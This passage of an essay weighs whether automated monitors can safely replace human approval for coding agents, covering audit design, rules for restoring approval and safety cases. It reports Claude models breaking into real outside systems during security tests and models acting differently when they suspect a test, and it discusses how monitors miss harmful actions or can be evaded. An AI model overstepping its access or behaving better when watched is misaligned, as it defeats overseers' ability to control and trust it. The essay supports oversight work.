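Once approval prompts are removed, nobody sees most of the actions an agent takes. A purely random audit rarely helps. If a team checks 300 allowed actions and finds no harm, it can conclude only that fewer than about 1% of all allowed actions are harmful, which it probably knew already. The team should instead check most deletions, payments and access changes, plus a small random sample of everything else. To estimate the overall rate of harm, it then has to weight each finding, so that a harmful action from a group in which it checked one in 1,000 counts as about 1,000 harmful actions.

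Auditors can miss incidents too. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the company's search for cases in which Claude models had broken into real outside systems during security tests. A misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet, although their instructions said they were in a simulation. A scan of about 141,000 transcripts found three incidents, but the AI agent used to find the relevant transcripts missed a set that contained a fourth.

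Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. It first looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and then had Claude review the 9.2 million transcripts that contained them. The search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. Filtering first makes an audit of this size practical, but the final reviewer was an AI model, which may miss the same problems as the agents it was checking.

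Two independent audits of the same actions can help estimate how many harmful ones both missed. If one audit finds 20 harmful actions, the other finds 15, and 10 appear in both, the estimated total is 20 × 15 / 10 = 30. Together the audits found 25 different harmful actions, so about five remain undiscovered. If both auditors tend to overlook the same kind of action, the true number is higher.

### What should bring approval back

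The team should write the rule for restoring approval before the trial starts, when nobody has a result to defend. Some events should restore approval immediately, such as a single loss above a set size, a missed audit, or a published method of evading the monitor that the monitor's maker has not fixed. For smaller harms, the rule should state how many must occur before approval is restored.

Suppose a team accepts an average of one moderately harmful action a month. If it restores approval after three such actions in a month, chance alone will trigger the rule about once a year. Raising the threshold to four reduces these false alarms to about one every four years, but if the true rate triples, the rule will trigger in only 35% of months, compared with 58% at the lower threshold. A team that can easily restore approval should choose the lower threshold.

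Auto mode already returns to human approval after repeated blocks in one session. This helps when an agent keeps attempting suspicious actions, but not when the monitor has stopped detecting harmful actions, because the actions it misses don't count as blocks. Only audits and incident reports can reveal that failure.

If the monitor has a flaw, the team could send the affected actions to a trained reviewer or forbid them until the maker fixes the flaw. It can leave approval off for unaffected actions. Bringing back the old prompts may be the wrong response, because people who stopped 14% of dangerous commands would still do worse than a flawed monitor that stops half.

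### Why the evidence expires

Trajectory Labs tested the versions of Claude Code and Codex available on 17 July 2026. Anthropic published the results on 7 August and noted that OpenAI had released a new Auto-review the week before, which could change the results. A team that needs 295 days to collect 59 natural cases will probably see several new versions in that time.

Different changes call for different tests. When the monitor changes, the team can replay its stored cases, which takes only computing time, and check whether the new version misses any that the old one caught. A new agent needs another silent run because it may make mistakes that the stored cases don't contain. When a tool is added, the team must check whether the monitor reviews the tool's actions at all. Attackers can learn new methods even when no product changes, so the team also needs to repeat the outside attack tests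 on a schedule.

This testing takes time and computing power. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that the pace of development and the cost of computing are making it hard even for specialists to evaluate the most advanced models. A team could set its test results to expire, so that human approval is required again after three months, or after a major update, unless someone has repeated the relevant tests.

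Old test results also become less reliable as AI systems get harder to monitor. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body that tests advanced models before release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that let monitors catch misbehaviour are weakening. In the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) say that some are weakening faster than they expected. A monitor's hit rate against last year's agent may therefore overstate how much misbehaviour it would catch in this year's.

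AISI also found that models sometimes behave differently when monitored. An agent that suspects a test may avoid harmful actions it would take in real use, which would make the measured rate of harm too low. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses audits in which Anthropic used tools that examine a model's internal states. In 43% of the transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, the model appeared to treat the situation as a test and let that affect a substantive choice, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. The post objects that Anthropic says little about how this suspicion changed the model's behaviour, so nobody can correct the results for it.

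Silent runs and randomised trials reduce this problem because the agent is doing real work. Planted requests can also reduce it, if the team changes only what the approver sees and the agent gets no hint of the change. Tests in artificial environments are still needed for actions too dangerous to try on live systems, but good results from them deserve less confidence.

### From test results to a safety case

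A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Aviation and nuclear power rely on them. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing certain kinds of training run on their most advanced models. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star", because new capabilities make AI models hard to analyse as rigorously as aircraft.

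OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* followed in November. It describes safeguards for research, internal use and public release, with a review before a model moves from one stage to the next. These safety cases concern whole models, but a team can write one for a single kind of action. For example, "The agent may delete merged branches that the user created" is a claim narrow enough to test. The team would list the evidence for each of the six premises, the versions tested, and what would prove the claim wrong. Whoever has to approve the change could then see if premise 3 had no evidence.

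Such a document can also make weak evidence look impressive, particularly if the people who want to remove approval write it. Someone with no stake in the decision should try to find flaws in the argument.

### Who has to prove what

Defenders of monitors can object that human approval never had to pass any of these tests. Makers shipped approval prompts because they seemed prudent, and Anthropic published the testers' 13.6% hit rate only when it was replacing the prompts as the default. Waiting for proof can also do harm. Suppose agents propose a million actions a month, of which 100 are harmful. At the hit rates from Anthropic's experiment, people would let 86 of them run and the monitor 11. In each month of further testing, 75 more harmful actions would run than if the monitor had taken over immediately.

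The objection is a good reason to test human approvers and monitors by the same standard. A team that keeps human approval should measure how many harmful actions its reviewers stop rather than assume they read carefully. But the objection doesn't justify replacing one untested safeguard with another. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) says that many monitoring techniques are new and that their effectiveness and limits are poorly understood. A monitor can also fail for every user at once, and it can't give consent.

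The burden of proof should depend on what a monitor replaces and whom its mistakes would harm. Users who already run agents without checks lose no safeguard when they switch to a monitor, so modest evidence is enough. If the user can reverse an edit in seconds, someone who wants to keep the approval prompt should have to show that it catches any mistakes. When a mistake could destroy customers' data, whoever wants to remove approval should have to show that this is safe, because the customers gain little from the saved time and never agreed to the risk.

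Makers have to supply most of the evidence, because they control the monitor and see far more sessions than any customer. They should publish which versions they tested, the false-alarm rates, and the other figures missing from Anthropic's comparison. Customers still have to test what is specific to their own setup, such as permissions, backups and shared resources.

A very small test can expose a bad monitor. In AmPermBench, auto mode's monitor stopped 5 of 22 harmful branch deletions. If each decision were independent, a monitor that weak would have about a 0.06% chance of stopping five in a row. The programmer's team could test its monitor on five harmful deletions of colleagues' branches in a copy of the project, mixed with permitted deletions so that blocking everything doesn't pass. If the monitor allows several of the harmful ones, the team knows within an hour to keep the approval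 step. If it stops all five, its true miss rate could still be as high as 45%, so the team would need many more cases before trusting it with branches that nobody can recover.
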